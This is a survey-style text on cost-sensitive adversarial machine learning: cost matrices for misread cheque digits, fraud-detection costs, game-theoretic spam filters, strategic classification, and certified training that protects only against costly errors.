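Hartnett and colleagues say they chose these values mostly arbitrarily. They ask, for example, whether software that mistakes a malignant tumour for a benign one has made an error 10, 100 or 1,000 times worse than the reverse. In their own values, a miss costs 40 times as much as a false alarm. For images of skin lesions, Xin and colleagues set the ratio at 10 to 1.

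### The dishonest payee and the dishonest payer

Zhang and Evans call their squared cost for upward misreadings the small-large matrix:

C(j, k) = (k − j)² if k is greater than j, and 0 otherwise.

A second matrix, large-small, gives a cost only to downward misreadings:

C(j, k) = (j − k)² if k is less than j, and 0 otherwise.

The small-large matrix fits a dishonest payee, who wants the bank to pay him more than the cheque says. The large-small matrix fits a dishonest payer, who writes a cheque for $701 and hopes the bank will take only $401 from his account. The payer has the harder job. He has to alter the paper cheque before he hands it over, and the alteration must still work after somebody else scans or photographs it. The payee expects $701 and will probably complain. Under the US rules on encoding errors, the payer's bank can still charge him the remaining $300 if he has enough money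 in his account.

Each matrix is the other with its rows and columns swapped, so it is easy to defend against the wrong person by mistake. Zhang and Evans put the true class in the rows, while Elkan, like Hartnett and colleagues, puts the predicted class there. A programmer who copied the payee's matrix into software that follows Elkan's convention would protect the bank against dishonest payers and leave it open to dishonest payees.

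### The same digit in a different place

Neither matrix measures the money gained from an error. A payee whose 4 is read as a 7 gains three times as much as if it were read as a 5, but the matrix of squared differences makes the error nine times as costly. Zhang and Evans give no reason for squaring the difference. Using plain differences would remove this distortion, but the matrix would still ignore the digit's place in the amount, which causes a larger one.

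As an illustration, take two misreadings of a $401 cheque:

| Misreading | Place | Cost in the payee's matrix | Payee's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 taken for 7 | Hundreds | 9 | $300 |
| 1 taken for 9 | Units | 64 | $8 |

The matrix makes the second error about seven times as serious as the first, though the second brings in less than 3% as much money. Using the plain differences, 3 and 8, would still rank the two errors in the wrong order. No matrix over digits can rank errors correctly for every cheque, because a 4 may stand in the hundreds place on one cheque and the units place on another. It also has no entry for a missed decimal point, which would turn $40.10 into $4,010.

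The cost therefore has to depend on the individual input as well as its class. The *mlr Tutorial* (2016), which documents a machine-learning package, describes giving each input its own list of costs, one for every class the software might predict. On the $401 cheque, the payee would gain $100 to $500 if the software read the 4 as a digit from 5 to 9, but only $1 to $8 if it read the 1 as a digit from 2 to 9.

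Fraud detection has long needed such instance-dependent costs. In 2001, Elkan put the size of a card payment into a cost matrix, because approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the whole amount. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) uses the same idea to build a detector. Missing a fraudulent transfer costs its amount, A. Raising an alarm costs a fixed sum, c, for investigating the transfer and contacting the customer. The bank pays c even when the alarm is correct, so a correct prediction can have a cost too.

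Under the rule of lowest expected cost, the bank should block a transfer whose probability of fraud is s when

s × A > c, that is, when s > c/A.

Höppner and colleagues give the example of a €1,000 transfer with a 10% chance of fraud. Letting it through costs €100 on average, and an alarm might cost €10, so the bank should block it. A €50 transfer with the same chance of fraud has an expected loss of only €5, so the bank should let it through. The chance of fraud above which the bank should block is 1% for the first transfer and 20% for the second.

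They also score a detector by the money it saves. If alarms were free, the score would be the share of fraudulent money the detector stops. A detector that stops nine frauds of €20 each and misses one of €5,000 catches 90% of the frauds but only about 3.5% of the money.

The same reasoning applies to what the adversary earns. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, point out that getting a fraudulent payment of $2,000 past a detector can be much more profitable than getting one of $200 through. They describe Zhang and Evans as a notable exception to the practice of treating all adversarial examples as equally important. But Zhang and Evans vary the cost only between pairs of classes, so every 4 misread as a 7 costs the same. Kireev and colleagues vary the gain from one input to the next, but they have only two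 classes. Cheques require both multiple classes and gains that vary by input, because the gain depends on the true amount and on the wrong amount the software reads.

### Scoring a classifier against the matrix

A cost matrix doesn't show which errors an adversary could force. Zhang and Evans use a proof to rule some of them out. For an image x of class j and a target class k, they compute J(x, k), a lower bound on the score for j minus the score for k under any alteration within the adversary's budget. If J(x, k) is zero or more, no such alteration can push k above j, so the image is certified against that error. If J(x, k) is negative, the proof fails, and the error may or may not be possible.

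For a matrix of ones and zeros, they then measure the cost-sensitive robust error. Call a target k costly for an image of class j if C(j, k) is greater than zero. The error is

(images with J(x, k) < 0 for at least one costly k) ÷ (images with at least one costly k).

The error is calculated only over images that have a costly target, which makes the percentages for different matrices hard to compare. A network that Zhang and Evans trained for overall robustness had an error of 10.08% when only mistaking a 4 for a 9 mattered, and 2.23% when only mistaking another digit for a 1 mattered. The second percentage is lower but represents twice as many unprotected images, 198 out of 8,865 compared with 99 out of 982.

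For real-valued costs they use the robust cost:

robust cost = (1/n) × Σₓ Σₖ C(j, k) × [J(x, k) < 0].

Here n is the number of images with at least one costly target. The first sum runs over those images and the second over each image's costly targets. The square bracket equals 1 when the proof fails and 0 when it succeeds. The network that Zhang and Evans trained for overall robustness had a robust cost of 2.245 with the payee's matrix and 3.344 with the payer's, although the highest possible scores are similar, about 85 and 82 respectively. By this measure, the network protected less well against a dishonest payer than against a dishonest payee.

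The formula treats each image separately, so a bank could replace C(j, k) with the dollar cost of the error on each cheque, and the proofs would stay the same.

The second sum is harder to defend. Suppose the proof for an image of a 0 fails for two targets, 8 and 9. With the payee's matrix, the robust cost for this image is 64 + 81 = 145. But the software reads the digit only once, so the adversary can cause only one of the two errors and collect at most 81. On the 10,000 MNIST test images, a network with no certificates has a robust cost of about 84.8 with the payee's matrix, while the largest single cost on each image averages only about 29.1.

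The sum does not inflate every score in the same proportion, so it can rank two networks wrongly. For example, for the same image of a 0, suppose one network lacks a certificate only against 9, while another lacks certificates against 5, 6 and 7. Their robust costs are 81 and 25 + 36 + 49 = 110, so the first network looks safer. Yet if every missing certificate means a possible attack, the forger can collect 81 from the first network and only 49 from the second.

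Zhang and Evans use the sum because they consider an image more costly if an adversary can push it into more of the costly classes. This is reasonable when the adversary can't choose freely among those classes, or when many failed proofs don't correspond to real attacks, because each extra class then gives him another chance to succeed. The sum is also never smaller than the largest single cost, so a low robust cost guarantees a low worst case. But a defender who expects the adversary to pick the most costly error available should replace the second sum with a maximum. The cost-sensitive robust error already works like a maximum, because it counts an image once however many costly targets lack a certificate. Xin and colleagues replaced the proof with a statistical guarantee but kept the sum.

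### Whose cost is it?

Zhang and Evans define each entry of the matrix as the potential harm to whoever deploys the model. But they justify the matrix by arguing that only some errors are valuable to an adversary, and their cheque matrices give a cost to the errors that a forger would want. Xin and colleagues combine both ideas in one definition, in which a positive entry means that the error does harm and a zero means that an attacker has no significant incentive to cause it. This leaves no clear entry for an error that does harm without benefiting any attacker, such as reading an honest customer's $401 cheque as $101. Hartnett and colleagues make explicit the assumption that the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, by treating attack and defence as a zero-sum game.

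In theft, the forger's gain nearly equals the loss, since the money comes out of somebody's account. The bank also has to pay a clerk to sort out the mistake, but if that costs about the same for every error, ranking the errors by gain or by loss still gives the same order.

The order can change even on a cheque. In this invented example, a forger alters a $401 cheque drawn on an account that holds $800 and can make the software read it as either $701 or $901.

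| The software reads | Forger's gain | Bank's loss |
|---|---|---|
| $701 | $300 | $320 |
| $901 | $0 | $500 |

If the software reads $701, the bank pays that amount and later loses the extra $300 plus $20 in handling. If the software reads $901, the account can't cover the amount, so the bank returns a good cheque unpaid and pays its customer $500 in compensation. The forger gets nothing. A rational forger therefore aims for $701, and the bank loses $320.

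Suppose the bank can prevent only one of these errors. If it looks only at its own losses, it will prevent the $901 reading, which the forger never wanted, and still lose $320. If it prevents the $701 reading instead, the forger has no reason to attack. The bank needs the table of gains to predict which of the available errors he will choose, and the table of losses to work out what that error will cost.

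A bank that can use only one table should normally use its losses. In the example, the losses show that no attacker can cost the bank more than $500 on this cheque, even a vandal trying to do as much damage as possible. A table of gains would give the $901 reading a zero and leave the bank unprotected against the vandal.

This caution may lead the bank to waste effort guarding against attacks that nobody would carry out. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, call it "overly pessimistic" to assume that an adversary will do the greatest possible damage when his interests are not the exact opposite of the defender's. In their example, a fraudster wants to make as much money as he can from stolen account details, while the email provider trying to stop him wants to catch nearly all spam and block almost no genuine mail. Brückner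 and colleagues therefore give each side its own set of weights, which can vary with the class and with the individual email.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) had already separated the attacker's gain from the defender's loss by giving a spammer and a spam filter separate tables of costs and benefits. Blocking a genuine email has a cost in the filter's table and a value of zero in the spammer's, while letting a spam email through has a cost for the filter and a benefit for the spammer. The spammer's total also includes the cost of altering his emails.

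Giving each side its own table requires more information than using one table. Dalvi and colleagues assume that each side knows the other's table, which they admit is unlikely in practice, although they think each could make a rough guess. This may explain why later work on certificates used only one. A certificate holds against every adversary who stays within the budget, so researchers can issue one without knowing what the adversary wants, but they still need to know this to decide which errors to certify against.

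A single matrix is most misleading when the harm is large and no adversary profits from it, as with a missed tumour. Xin and colleagues justify their 10-to-1 ratio by the harm to the patient, which is a good reason to avoid the error but doesn't show that anyone would alter an image to cause it. An adversary might prefer the opposite error. A dishonest clinic that charges for operations would gain if the software mistook a benign lesion for a malignant one, and the 10-to-1 matrix gives that error the lower cost.

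## How do models treat an adversary who weighs gain against effort?

A table of gains lists the errors an adversary would like to cause, but not what he must give up to cause them. This manipulation cost may be money, working time or lost function, as when a spammer disguises an advertisement so heavily that it no longer sells anything. A perturbation budget represents the cost crudely, because it assigns no cost to changes up to ε and rules out anything larger.

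Game-theoretic models replace this fixed limit with a comparison. Write g(x′) for what the adversary gains by submitting x′, and c(x, x′) for what it costs him to turn x into x′. He chooses the x′ for which

g(x′) − c(x, x′)

is largest, and leaves the input alone if no change would bring a profit. Game theorists call this choice his best response. The defender should then pick the rule that works best after the adversary has responded to it, which may differ from the rule that works best on untouched inputs.

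### Two cheques and two alterations

In this invented example, a forger holds a cheque for $41 and a cheque for $401. He gains $30 if the bank's software reads the first as $71, and $300 if it reads the second as $701. He knows two ways to alter a cheque, neither of which fools a clerk. The light alteration costs him $5 and works only if the software accepts readings of moderate confidence. The heavy one costs $50 and works even if the software requires high confidence.

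The bank can choose its rule separately for small and large amounts. The lenient rule requires moderate confidence, the strict rule requires high confidence, and the third has a clerk read every cheque. Even without a forger, these rules cost the bank $10, $20 and $100 a day respectively for each range of amounts, because clerks also spend time on good cheques. The forger brings one small and one large cheque a day, and the bank loses whatever he gains.

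| Rule | Forger's response, $41 cheque | Bank's cost, small amounts | Forger's response, $401 cheque | Bank's cost, large amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | Light alteration, profit $25 | $40 | Light alteration, profit $295 | $310 |
| Strict | None, as the heavy alteration would lose him $20 | $20 | Heavy alteration, profit $250 | $320 |
| Clerk | None | $100 | None | $100 |

If nobody tampered with cheques, the lenient rule would be best for both ranges. A bank that expected the forger to use any alteration that works would still keep the lenient rule for small amounts, because the strict one would cost it $50 instead of $40. Once the bank considers the forger's effort, the strict rule becomes the best choice for small amounts, because he could still beat it but the gain wouldn't be worth the effort. For large amounts the strict rule is useless and the bank needs the clerk. Using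 the strict rule for small amounts and the clerk for large ones costs $120 a day, compared with $200 for the best single rule, which is to have a clerk read everything.

This result depends on the price of the heavy alteration. If it fell to $25, the forger would also alter the small cheque under the strict rule, and the bank would be better off with the lenient one. But the bank only needs to know that the price is above $30.

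### The spam game

Dalvi and colleagues built a model of this kind for spam. In their experiments, the spammer gains 20 for each spam email that gets through and, in the simplest version, loses 1 for each word he adds. The filter gains 1 for each email it classifies correctly and loses 1 for each spam email it lets through. It loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for each genuine email it blocks, depending on the experiment.

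The filter uses naive Bayes, which treats the words in an email as independent pieces of evidence and combines them into odds that the email is spam. With a penalty of 10 for blocking a genuine email, the rule of lowest expected cost blocks an email only if the odds exceed

(1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5 to 1,

which is a probability of about 85%. With a penalty of 1,000, the probability must exceed 99.8%.

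The spammer's best response is the set of changes that brings the odds down to this level with the least effort. Suppose each word he adds halves the odds. An email with odds of 999 to 1 then needs eight extra words, which leaves him a profit of 12. An email with odds of 10 million to 1 needs 21 words, which is more than success is worth, so he leaves it alone and the filter blocks it. Real words lower the odds by different amounts, which makes the best set hard to find in general. Dalvi and colleagues give an approximate method that is fast enough in practice.

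The filter's designer can respond in turn. Naive Bayes estimates how likely a spammer is to write a given email x, but the filter sees the altered email x′. The adjusted filter therefore uses

P(x′ arrives | spam) = Σₓ P(x | spam),

where the sum runs over every email x that the spammer would turn into x′, including x′ itself if he would send it unaltered. The probabilities for genuine email stay the same, because in this model only the spammer changes anything.

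Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on 2,412 genuine messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam emails. These are the results with a penalty of 10:

| What the spammer can do | Spam missed by naive Bayes | Spam missed by the adjusted filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 of 481 | – |
| Add words at a cost of 1 each | 481 | 93 |
| Add words at a cost that depends on their length | 477 | 94 |
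| Replace words with synonyms at a cost of 1 each | 408 | 164 |

When the spammer could add words at a cost of 1 each, every spam email got past naive Bayes. The adjusted filter restored the original performance and also let through the two genuine emails that naive Bayes had blocked. Under the filter's table of costs, the average value per email is 0.93 for naive Bayes without an attack, 0.66 for naive Bayes under attack, and 0.94 for the adjusted filter under attack.

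An attack can leave the filter slightly better off because a spammer who can disguise an obvious spam email with little effort will not send it undisguised. The adjusted filter therefore classifies an email that looks like obvious spam as genuine.

The adjusted filter is fragile because it assumes that the spammer follows a particular strategy. Naive Bayes caught 387 unaltered spam emails, and every one was worth the spammer's effort to disguise. By its formula, the adjusted filter should then give the original versions zero probability of being spam, and let all 387 through if a careless spammer sent them unchanged. The experiment couldn't reveal this weakness because the simulated spammer always followed the assumed strategy.

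### What it costs to find the cheapest change

The spammer in Dalvi's model knows exactly how the filter weighs each word. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) consider a spammer who can only send test emails and see which ones the filter blocks. He needs to find an email that gets through with close to the least possible effort, which doesn't require reconstructing the whole filter.

How hard it is for the adversary to find the lowest-cost email that gets past a filter depends on both the filter and the costs. Lowd and Meek study linear filters, which add up a weight for each feature of an email and block it if the total exceeds a threshold. If the features can take any numerical value, the adversary can get as close as he likes to the lowest possible cost with a manageable number of queries. If each feature only records whether a word is present, it can be very hard even to find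 out whether a given word matters. But if every change costs the same, he can still always find an email that passes at no more than twice the lowest cost.

They tested this second result on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, one using naive Bayes and the other a related method called maximum entropy. In 1,000 runs for each combination of filter and word list, half of the successful runs gave these results or lower:

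| Filter | Words the adversary could try | Median words changed | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common ones | 34 | 25,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 from a dictionary | 10 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common ones | 12 | 10,000 |

More than half of the emails took at most 17% more effort than the minimum, and none took over 50% more. The method could not start in 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maximum entropy runs, though Lowd and Meek expect a real spammer would usually succeed by starting from different emails.

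Their cost function counts changed words but not queries. Against naive Bayes, the longer word list saves about 11 words at the median but needs 236,000 more queries. This could be worthwhile for a spammer, who can search once and send the same disguised email to a million people. If the search costs s and he uses the result n times, he makes a profit when

n × (g − c) > s.

A cheque forger is in a weaker position, because he can normally deposit a cheque only once. In the attack on commercial cheque-reading software, each success took more than 10,000 queries, and the researchers had to search again for every cheque. If one search found an alteration that worked on many cheques, the cost per cheque would fall. Suppose the $50 for the heavy alteration in the invented example were all spent on the search. Spread over ten small cheques, it would be $5 each, and the strict rule would no longer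 deter him.

### Moving first

A bank or an email provider usually installs its software first, and the adversary then probes it. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) builds this order into the training of a spam filter. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a choice and the other sees it before replying. For every filter the designer might choose, the method works out how the senders would change their emails, then looks for the filter that does best against the changed emails. The invented bank chose its rules in the same way.

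The senders' losses need not be the opposite of the filter's. Brückner and Scheffer treat all senders, honest and dishonest, as a single player who wants his emails delivered and incurs a penalty for every change he makes to them. He and the recipient both want genuine email delivered. When the penalty was small, the simulated senders added about 15 words to each spam email and deleted about 18, but added and deleted fewer than two words in each genuine one. When the penalty was large, they barely changed the spam either.

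In one version of the game, the solution closely resembles an existing method that draws a boundary between two classes and keeps the training examples at a distance from it where possible. The game's solution requires a larger distance on the spam side, and this distance grows as changes take less effort.

Brückner and Scheffer trained each filter on 400 old emails and tested it on later ones from the same collection. They compared the filters at 20 points in time in each of four collections, and counted how often one was significantly better than another. Their most successful version, which assumes the senders have interests of their own, beat ordinary logistic regression 57 times and lost to it 5 times. It also beat a version that assumes the senders want to do the filter as much harm as possible, by 48 to 9.

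These tests used real later emails, whereas Dalvi and colleagues simulated the attacks. But the spam also changed for reasons unrelated to any filter, and none of it was a response to the filters in the study. The advantage shrank as the training sets grew, and it nearly vanished on a collection that covered only about three months. Brückner and Scheffer gave every email the same weight because they had no information about individual costs. The results therefore support modelling the two sides as having separate interests, but they don't show whether assigning unequal costs to different errors improves a filter.

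The order of moves affects what the designer must assume. Brückner and colleagues study a game in which both sides choose at the same time and the designer looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side would want to change alone. Brückner and Scheffer warn that this protects the designer only if there is exactly one such pair, the adversary plays his part in it, and he knows nothing about the filter beforehand. An adversary who can send test emails violates the last condition. In the Stackelberg game he may know everything about the filter but must still act in his own interest. Assuming full knowledge is usually pessimistic, because email providers and card companies don't publish full descriptions of their defences. In practice the simultaneous game did about as well as the best Stackelberg version, winning 14 comparisons and losing 16.

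The word "adversarial" can also refer to a game in which nobody tampers with an input. Suppose that in the earlier tumour example, where a miss costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1, an opponent chooses whether the tumour is malignant. The safest plan is to answer "malignant" at random with probability 10/11, which makes the expected cost 10/11, or about 0.91, whichever class the opponent picks. *Adversarial Cost-Sensitive Classification* (Asif, Xing and colleagues, 2015) trains classifiers using a minimax game over a cost matrix, with an opponent whose choices must stay consistent with the training data. This opponent represents uncertainty about the data. The paper uses the game because training a classifier to minimise the actual costs directly is generally intractable. It reports benefits on ordinary cost-sensitive tasks, but these are not evidence of resistance to a forger.

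### When everyone wants the same label

So far, only dishonest people have had a reason to make large changes to what they submit, but in many decisions about people, such as school admissions or credit, nearly everyone wants the same answer and will spend money or effort to get it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting applicants, and the Contestant may then change his application at a cost. The Jury scores a point if its decision matches what the applicant deserved before the change. The Contestant gains 2 by moving from rejection to acceptance, so he makes a change only if it costs less than 2.

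Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that uses the number of books in a family's home to predict how well a child will do. If the school announces this, parents can buy books they never intend to read. Suppose the school wants to admit families with more than 100 books, and a place is worth the price of 60 books to each family. If it sets the bar at 101, every family with at least 42 books will get in, buying any it lacks. If it sets the bar at 160, a family with 101 books will buy the missing 59, while a family with 100 would have to spend as much as the place is worth and stays out. With the higher bar, the school admits exactly the families it wants, though many of them have to buy books they don't need.

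The arithmetic is easy because the starting and final numbers of books each have their own cost, and the cost of reaching 160 books depends only on those two. Hardt and colleagues call such costs separable. With separable costs, every applicant who makes a change chooses the lowest-cost application that the rule accepts. The Jury therefore only has to choose one number, the cost of that application. It can then find a nearly optimal rule efficiently, even if the true standard for a deserving applicant is too complicated to learn.

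The problem is much harder for general costs. Hardt and colleagues prove that if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no efficient method can always get close to the best rule, even for costs that behave like distances. The cost of altering an image of a cheque depends on how much the new image differs from the old one, so it is closer to this hard case than to the example of the books. But the proof concerns the worst case, so a particular bank's problem might still be manageable.

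They also tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a rough estimate of the revenue a spammer would lose by making each change. Removing a link to malware, for example, is expensive because the review no longer serves its purpose. Their classifier was more accurate than a standard one even when there was only a little gaming and the cost estimates were substantially wrong, which suggests that such models can tolerate some error in those estimates.

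The game of Dalvi and colleagues is not zero-sum, although Hardt and colleagues list it among earlier zero-sum games. When the filter blocks a genuine email, it loses at least 10 units of utility and the spammer gains nothing. But Hardt and colleagues' main objection to zero-sum games is sound, because both sides benefit when a good student gets into a good school.

### Budgets in money

In the school game, acceptance is worth the same to everyone. Kireev and colleagues drop this assumption for tabular data, such as records of card payments, where each column has its own meaning. Changing a payment from $200 to $201 and changing the device from an Android phone to an iPhone can be compared by price, even though they share no measure of distance. The price can also depend on the direction of the change, so raising a value may cost more than lowering it.

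They consider two kinds of adversary. One has a fixed budget in money and makes any change he can afford that gets him past the detector. The other attacks only if his profit reaches some minimum τ. If his gain g(x) depends only on the record he starts from, he will spend up to

ε(x) = g(x) − τ,

so every record has its own perturbation budget. Suppose the cheque forger wants a profit of at least $20. He will then spend up to $10 on the $41 cheque and up to $280 on the $401 one. A single budget of $50 would overestimate his effort on the small cheque and underestimate it on the large one.

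Kireev and colleagues trained classifiers against two adversaries, one with the same budget for every record and one who cared about profit, and evaluated them on three datasets. Defences built against the fixed-budget adversary sometimes made the classifier less robust against the one who cared about profit. Defences built against the profit-seeking adversary worked well against both.

The adversary in these models doesn't need to keep the change to an input invisible. On a cheque, a person who can still read the true amount can catch the software's mistake. Nobody checks a payment record this way, and a fraudster who gets $2,000 through instead of $200 doesn't mind that the records look different. The usual definition of an adversarial example, which requires the change to be invisible, would exclude some of the attacks that matter most to a bank.

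A defender rarely knows what an alteration costs the adversary. Kireev and colleagues point out that a lower bound is enough, because a system that resists an adversary with low costs also resists one with higher costs. If the adversary cares about profit, the defender also needs an upper bound on the gain. Cautious bounds are safe but can be expensive. In the invented example, a bank that assumed the heavy alteration might cost only $1 would abandon the strict rule for small amounts and pay $40 a day instead of $20.

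### Adversaries who do not fit the model

Dalvi and colleagues make the standard game-theory assumption that each side knows the other's costs and gains. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) calls this unrealistic in security, where opponents have good reasons to hide such information.

A Bayesian defender replaces the unknown values with probabilities. Suppose the bank thinks there is a probability q that the forger can make the heavy alteration for less than $30. For small amounts, the strict rule then has an expected cost of

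$20 + q × $30,

compared with $40 for the lenient rule. The strict rule is better as long as q is below two thirds, so even a rough guess can settle the matter.

The approach has also had some success on spam. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) describes a test in which a spammer added one word that is common in genuine email and rare in spam. The accuracy of a naive Bayes filter fell from 88.6% to 76.1%, and the share of spam it missed rose from 19% to 50%, although that share varied widely between repetitions. *Adversarial Classification: An Adversarial Risk Analysis Approach* (2018) reports that a filter with a probabilistic model of the spammer beat naive Bayes on both clean and attacked email. As the filter's uncertainty about the spammer grew, it missed more spam and marked more genuine email as spam.

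Allowing for uncertainty also helps against the careless spammer who got his unaltered emails past Dalvi's adjusted filter. If the designer allows even a small chance that a spammer will send an obvious advertisement undisguised, the filter no longer has to treat that advertisement as certainly genuine. The same applies to a spammer who miscalculates. But the designer still has to estimate how likely such behaviour is, and a confident wrong estimate can do as much damage as a wrong number in the original game.

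Most of these games last for only one round. A real forger may refrain from a profitable attack today because being caught would end his chances tomorrow. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) represents this trade-off in a single round by giving the attacker a reward for attacking and a penalty if the defender detects him, which can stand for the future attacks he would lose. The defender knows only the probability that she faces an attacker. Kireev and colleagues similarly suggest subtracting the expected penalty for detection from the gain.

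This can change the best rule again. Suppose a later check catches one altered cheque in five, in time to stop the payment, and the forger then loses an account that would have earned him another $1,000. Under the strict rule, his expected profit from altering the $401 cheque is

0.8 × $300 − $50 − 0.2 × $1,000 = −$10.

The forger leaves the cheque alone, and the bank no longer needs a clerk to read every large cheque. The strict rule with the later check is cheaper as long as the check costs less than $80 a day. The deterrent works only if the forger values his account, which he may not if he opened it under a stolen identity and can easily open another.

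Dalvi and colleagues also simulated many rounds in which the spammer and the filter took turns adapting to each other. The adjusted filter did better than naive Bayes in every round, but when the spammer could only add words, its performance kept alternating between two levels. Words typical of genuine email helped the spammer until he had used them so often that the next filter associated them with spam. He then stopped using them, and the filter after that treated them as signs of genuine email again.

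## Can a classifier be trained and certified against only the costly errors?

A filter designed using a game-theoretic model protects its owner only if the spammer behaves roughly as the designer expects. A certificate instead holds for every alteration within the perturbation budget, whichever one the attacker chooses. Researchers have built certificates that rule out only the costly errors, and have trained networks so that more images can be certified this way. In their tests, this training left far fewer images exposed to costly errors than training against all errors equally, usually with little or no loss of accuracy on unaltered images. But the certificates cover only small alterations, and they do not cover the attack that fooled commercial cheque-reading software.

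### The case for protecting less

Training a classifier for overall robustness reduces its accuracy on unaltered inputs. In the experiments by Zhang and Evans, an ordinary network misread 0.91% of unaltered MNIST digits, while a network trained to resist every alteration within ε = 0.2 misread 3.39%. For the second network, the proof of robustness still failed for at least one wrong digit on 13.80% of the test images.

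The proof failed much more often for some pairs of digits than for others. The proof that a 1 cannot be misclassified as a 9 failed for 0.26% of the 1s, while the proof that a 4 cannot be misclassified as a 9 failed for 10.08% of the 4s. Zhang and Evans attribute this to how alike the digits look.

They argue that guarding against every error wastes capacity, because the weights that help to stop a 9 from becoming a 4 are of little use against a forger who only raises amounts. This is plausible, but their evidence is indirect. If capacity were the main constraint, the advantage of ignoring some errors should shrink as the network grows. They did not test this, because they used only one network design for each set of images.

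There is also a simpler reason to expect a gain, which would hold for a network of any size. Some handwritten digits lie about halfway between a 4 and a 9, and no classifier can protect them against both a change from 4 to 9 and a change from 9 to 4. If only the change from 4 to 9 matters, the network can move its boundary towards the 9s and read more of the doubtful digits as 4s. A forger then has to alter a 4 more before the network reads it as a 9, but the network misreads more 9s as 4s, an error the bank has decided to tolerate.

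### How a proof covers every alteration

Certifying that a 4 won't be read as a 9 requires finding the smallest lead the score for 4 can have over the score for 9 after any alteration within the budget. There are too many possible alterations of 784 pixels to try them all, and calculating the smallest lead exactly takes far too long except for tiny networks.

The difficulty comes from the network's units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs to get a total s, then passes on z = max(s, 0), which is s if s is positive and zero otherwise. This function has a kink at zero. With many such kinks, the set of scores that an adversary can produce has a very complicated shape.

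Eric Wong and Zico Kolter published a way round this in 2018, which Zhang and Evans adopt. The method first works out a lower limit ℓ and an upper limit u for each unit's total, given the adversary's budget. If the total could be either negative or positive, the method then replaces the exact rule with three looser conditions:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, and z ≤ u(s − ℓ)/(u − ℓ).

On a graph, these conditions enclose a triangle that contains the kinked line. The resulting set of possible scores, called a convex outer bound, is larger than the real one but has a simpler, convex shape. Finding the smallest lead over this larger set is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. Wong and Kolter save further time by using a second network, derived from the first, to compute a lower bound on the answer. The cost-sensitive scores use this bound, J(x, k).

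The larger set contains every score the adversary can produce, so if 4 stays ahead of 9 throughout it, no alteration within the budget can put 9 ahead. But the set also contains scores the network can never output, so 4 may fall behind 9 somewhere in it even when no attack can succeed. For example, in an invented network with two identical units, their shared total s can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the lead of 4 over 9 is 0.3 plus the first unit's output minus the second's. The two outputs are equal, so the true lead is always 0.3 and no attack can succeed. However, the looser conditions treat the units separately. At s = 0 they allow the first unit to output 0 and the second 0.5, which gives a lead of −0.2, so the proof fails even though the image is safe.

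For each image, the method produces a bound for each of the nine wrong digits. Certifying overall robustness requires all nine bounds to be at least zero. In the payee's matrix, only upward misreadings have a cost, so certifying a 4 requires only the bounds for 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 to be at least zero.

### Putting the costs into the training

Checking fewer bounds makes certificates easier to obtain for an existing network. Zhang and Evans go further and train the network to improve the bounds that matter. Training minimises

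ordinary loss + α × Σⱼ averageₓ log(1 + Σₖ C(j, k) × e^(−J(x, k))).

The ordinary loss trains the network to classify unaltered images correctly. The first sum runs over the seed classes that have a costly target, the average over the training images x of class j, and the inner sum over the costly targets k. Errors with zero cost drop out of the inner sum, so training discourages them only through the ordinary loss. Because the formula averages within each seed class, a rare class counts as much as a common one.

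Suppose that only two errors on a 4 matter: reading it as a 7, with a cost of 9, and reading it as a 9, with a cost of 25. If the bound J is 2 for both, the logarithm is about 1.72. Raising the bound for 9 from 2 to 3 lowers the logarithm by 0.48, while the same increase for 7 lowers it by only 0.15. Training therefore does more to raise the bound for 9.

Multiplying the penalty e^(−J) by a cost C is the same as subtracting ln C from the bound J, since C × e^(−J) equals e^(−(J − ln C)). At a cost of 25, a 4 needs a lead over the class 9 that is ln 25, or about 3.2, points larger than at a cost of 1 to incur the same penalty. At a cost of 9, the lead must be about 2.2 points larger. Costs that differ by a factor of nearly three therefore change the required lead by only about one point.

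The number α sets the balance between accuracy and protection. Zhang and Evans chose it separately for each cost matrix, using images held back from training. They considered only values that led to errors on fewer than 4% of unaltered digits, and kept the one with the lowest cost-sensitive robust error, which is the share of relevant images without a certificate.

### Which errors are easiest to prevent?

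These are some of their results on MNIST at ε = 0.2. The network trained for overall robustness misread 3.39% of the unaltered digits in every case.

| Costly errors | Pairs | Robust error, overall training | Robust error, cost-sensitive training | Unaltered digits misread, cost-sensitive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 taken for 9 | 1 | 10.08% | 1.02% | 3.00% |
| 2 taken for any other digit | 9 | 14.34% | 3.68% | 2.91% |
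| Any other digit taken for 1 | 9 | 2.23% | 0.14% | 3.29% |
| Ten pairs chosen at random | 10 | 5.01% | 2.18% | 3.18% |
| The ten most vulnerable pairs | 10 | 11.14% | 7.02% | 3.34% |
| Any odd digit taken for any other | 45 | 14.45% | 9.97% | 3.30% |

The gains are largest when few entries in the matrix carry a cost. The robust error falls by 90% with one costly pair, but by 31% with 45. Each additional costly pair leaves one fewer kind of error that the network can allow. In the last row, an odd digit must be safe against all nine wrong answers, just as under overall robustness, so the network can relax its protection only for even digits.

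The gain depends on which pairs are chosen as well as how many. Nine pairs that share the target 1 gain much more than the ten most vulnerable pairs. A likely reason is that a network can prevent every error in which another digit becomes a 1 by raising its threshold for answering 1. No single adjustment of this kind prevents errors spread over many unrelated pairs of similar-looking digits.

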